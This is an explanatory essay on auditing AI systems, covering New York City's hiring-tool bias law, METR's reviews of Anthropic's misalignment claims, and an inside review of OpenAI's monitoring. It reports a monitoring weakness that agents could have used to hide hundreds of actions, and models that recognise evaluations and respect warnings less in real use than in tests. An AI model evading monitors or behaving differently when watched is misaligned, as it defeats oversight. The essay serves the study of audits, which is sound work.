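Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post the audit publicly and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

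The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with it by posting a low one, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The city's rules give the auditor a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the auditor decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may even leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits under the law while building compliance software for their own firm. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the reliability of the data and the range of groups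 covered among the problems. For instance, candidates who don't state their sex or ethnicity can't be counted in the ratios, and they may not be typical.

Few employers seem to have posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Fewer than 5% of these employers had posted an audit, but the rest had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers make that judgement themselves. A jobseeker can't tell these cases apart from a violation, because in each one the website has no audit on it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". In Zhao's terms, the claim that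 an employer complied is undecidable, and the missing record is a list of the tools it uses.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had the same difficulty. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited its work between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, DiNapoli's auditors looked at 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The department had found one. The 17 are unproven, but even if half were not violations, DCWP would have missed far more than it found.

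According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's compliance reviews and its handling of complaints. A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. It also says that applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them. Applicants who don't know about a tool can't complain about it, so complaints are a poor way to find violations.

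An independent record would help here too. If the city could compare the customer lists of companies that sell hiring software with the posted audits, it would know which employers to question, just as the posting list shows which refusals are missing from the housing agency's log.

New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office said that its annual report in March documented a record number of tools. The record number may mean that agencies are reporting more carefully or just using more AI, and it doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list.

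### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Audits of the most advanced AI models address much broader claims. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, checking the company's reasoning and the evidence it had chosen to present, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

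Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. If a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, the same conclusion may not hold for a more capable successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR agreed that the risk was low, but an auditor can agree with a conclusion and still find that the argument for it fails. The more important finding was that Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion if the risk had been higher.

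The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully checked every sentence of the public report would still have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its feedback before publication led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The reviewers had started work under the older terms and did not have that access.

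METR had used a wider range of evidence a year earlier. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's review, the company had supplied internal documents and written answers and had let METR interview staff.

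METR has also judged conclusions separately from the evidence for them in reviews of a different claim, about AI speeding up AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much deeper access, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

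*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another difference between the private and public reports. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and gave a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions could be accurate, but "about two" would have shown the public more clearly how close the company was to the threshold.

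### How access limits conclusions

Most outside audits of leading models once relied on queries alone, a practice that Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) criticised in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and even if 10,000 prompts produce nothing dangerous, the next one might. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal numbers, use them to find harmful inputs more efficiently, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents and training data, because auditors can learn little from a model's answers about how the company built and tested it.

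In a pilot in the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices and could see its internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses in about three weeks, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The monitoring records would then have been incomplete. Querying a public chatbot would be unlikely to have revealed this weakness, because it was in an internal system.

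The terms of the pilot limited what people outside it could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

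| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can therefore examine in some depth how Claude behaves inside Anthropic, but it would have to rely on the company for any claim that depends on customers' conversations.

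"METR reviewed it" could thus mean that someone read a report or that a team spent weeks inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper suggests level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The levels would show how much readers have to take on trust, much as "limited" and "reasonable" do in accounting, but not whether the company passed.

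An audit also needs the right scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) over one month. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues for regular assessments of whole companies instead of a review of each new model. One advantage is that company-wide assessments can cover models used only by the company's own staff, which a review triggered by a product launch may miss.

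### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An organisation that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. When plants hired their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

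Like the ordinary plants, employers under Local Law 144 hire their own auditors. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR runs on donations and takes no compensation for its audits, although the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and an evaluator can't evaluate their next model without access to it.

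Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and the two are socially too close. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

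METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence is evidence against the idea that METR is simply lenient, but Anthropic still controls METR's access. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it, but as long as access is voluntary, the company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. A regulator would remove that power if it assigned auditors, guaranteed their access, and funded the system through a levy on the whole industry.

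### Systems that recognise an audit

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust gases during ordinary driving.

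AI models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that this might weaken Anthropic's alignment results for Claude Opus 4.6. The problem may be growing. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but an auditor could not take the rate of bad behaviour in real use directly from the scores.

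Records of past use avoid much of this difficulty. If an auditor decides in May to examine the refusals from March, neither the model nor the caseworkers can change how they behaved. They could still have been careful throughout March because they expected an audit at some point, but then expecting the audit improved their decisions. The remaining risk is that someone changes the records before the auditor sees them, but an outside checkpoint from March would reveal the change.

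### The case for lighter audits and for deeper ones

Light audits are much cheaper. If an auditor needs half an hour per case, checking 300 refusals against the full file takes 150 hours, while checking all 9,500 would take 4,750 hours. A small employer that buys one hiring tool could not pay for an audit like METR's, which involved eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. If only expensive audits are available, such employers may avoid them or decide that the law doesn't cover their tool.

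Trade secrets and security are harder to weigh. AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could later take what they learned to a rival. Each additional person with access to a model's internals could also leak them or be targeted by someone who wants to steal the model. Even published findings can do harm. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November reports. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster too.

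That is a reason to keep some details from the public, but not from the auditor. Brinsa objects that the public got a verdict but little of the evidence. The auditor can partly remedy this by stating whether the missing material mattered. METR had the right to do this in its November review, and it describes all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. This means readers no longer have to trust the company's choice of what to leave out, though they still have to trust METR.

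The case for deeper audits is that they have found things lighter ones could not. The OpenAI pilot exposed a gap in the company's monitoring, and METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's safeguards after seeing the company's unpublished examples. Just preparing for an outside audit led Anthropic to the transcripts its own search had missed.

How deep an audit needs to go depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can check that the housing agency logged every refusal by comparing two lists of claim numbers, which takes perhaps an afternoon and doesn't require seeing the scoring model. But an auditor judging whether an AI company would notice one of its agents misbehaving has to examine the monitoring system from inside and try to get past it.
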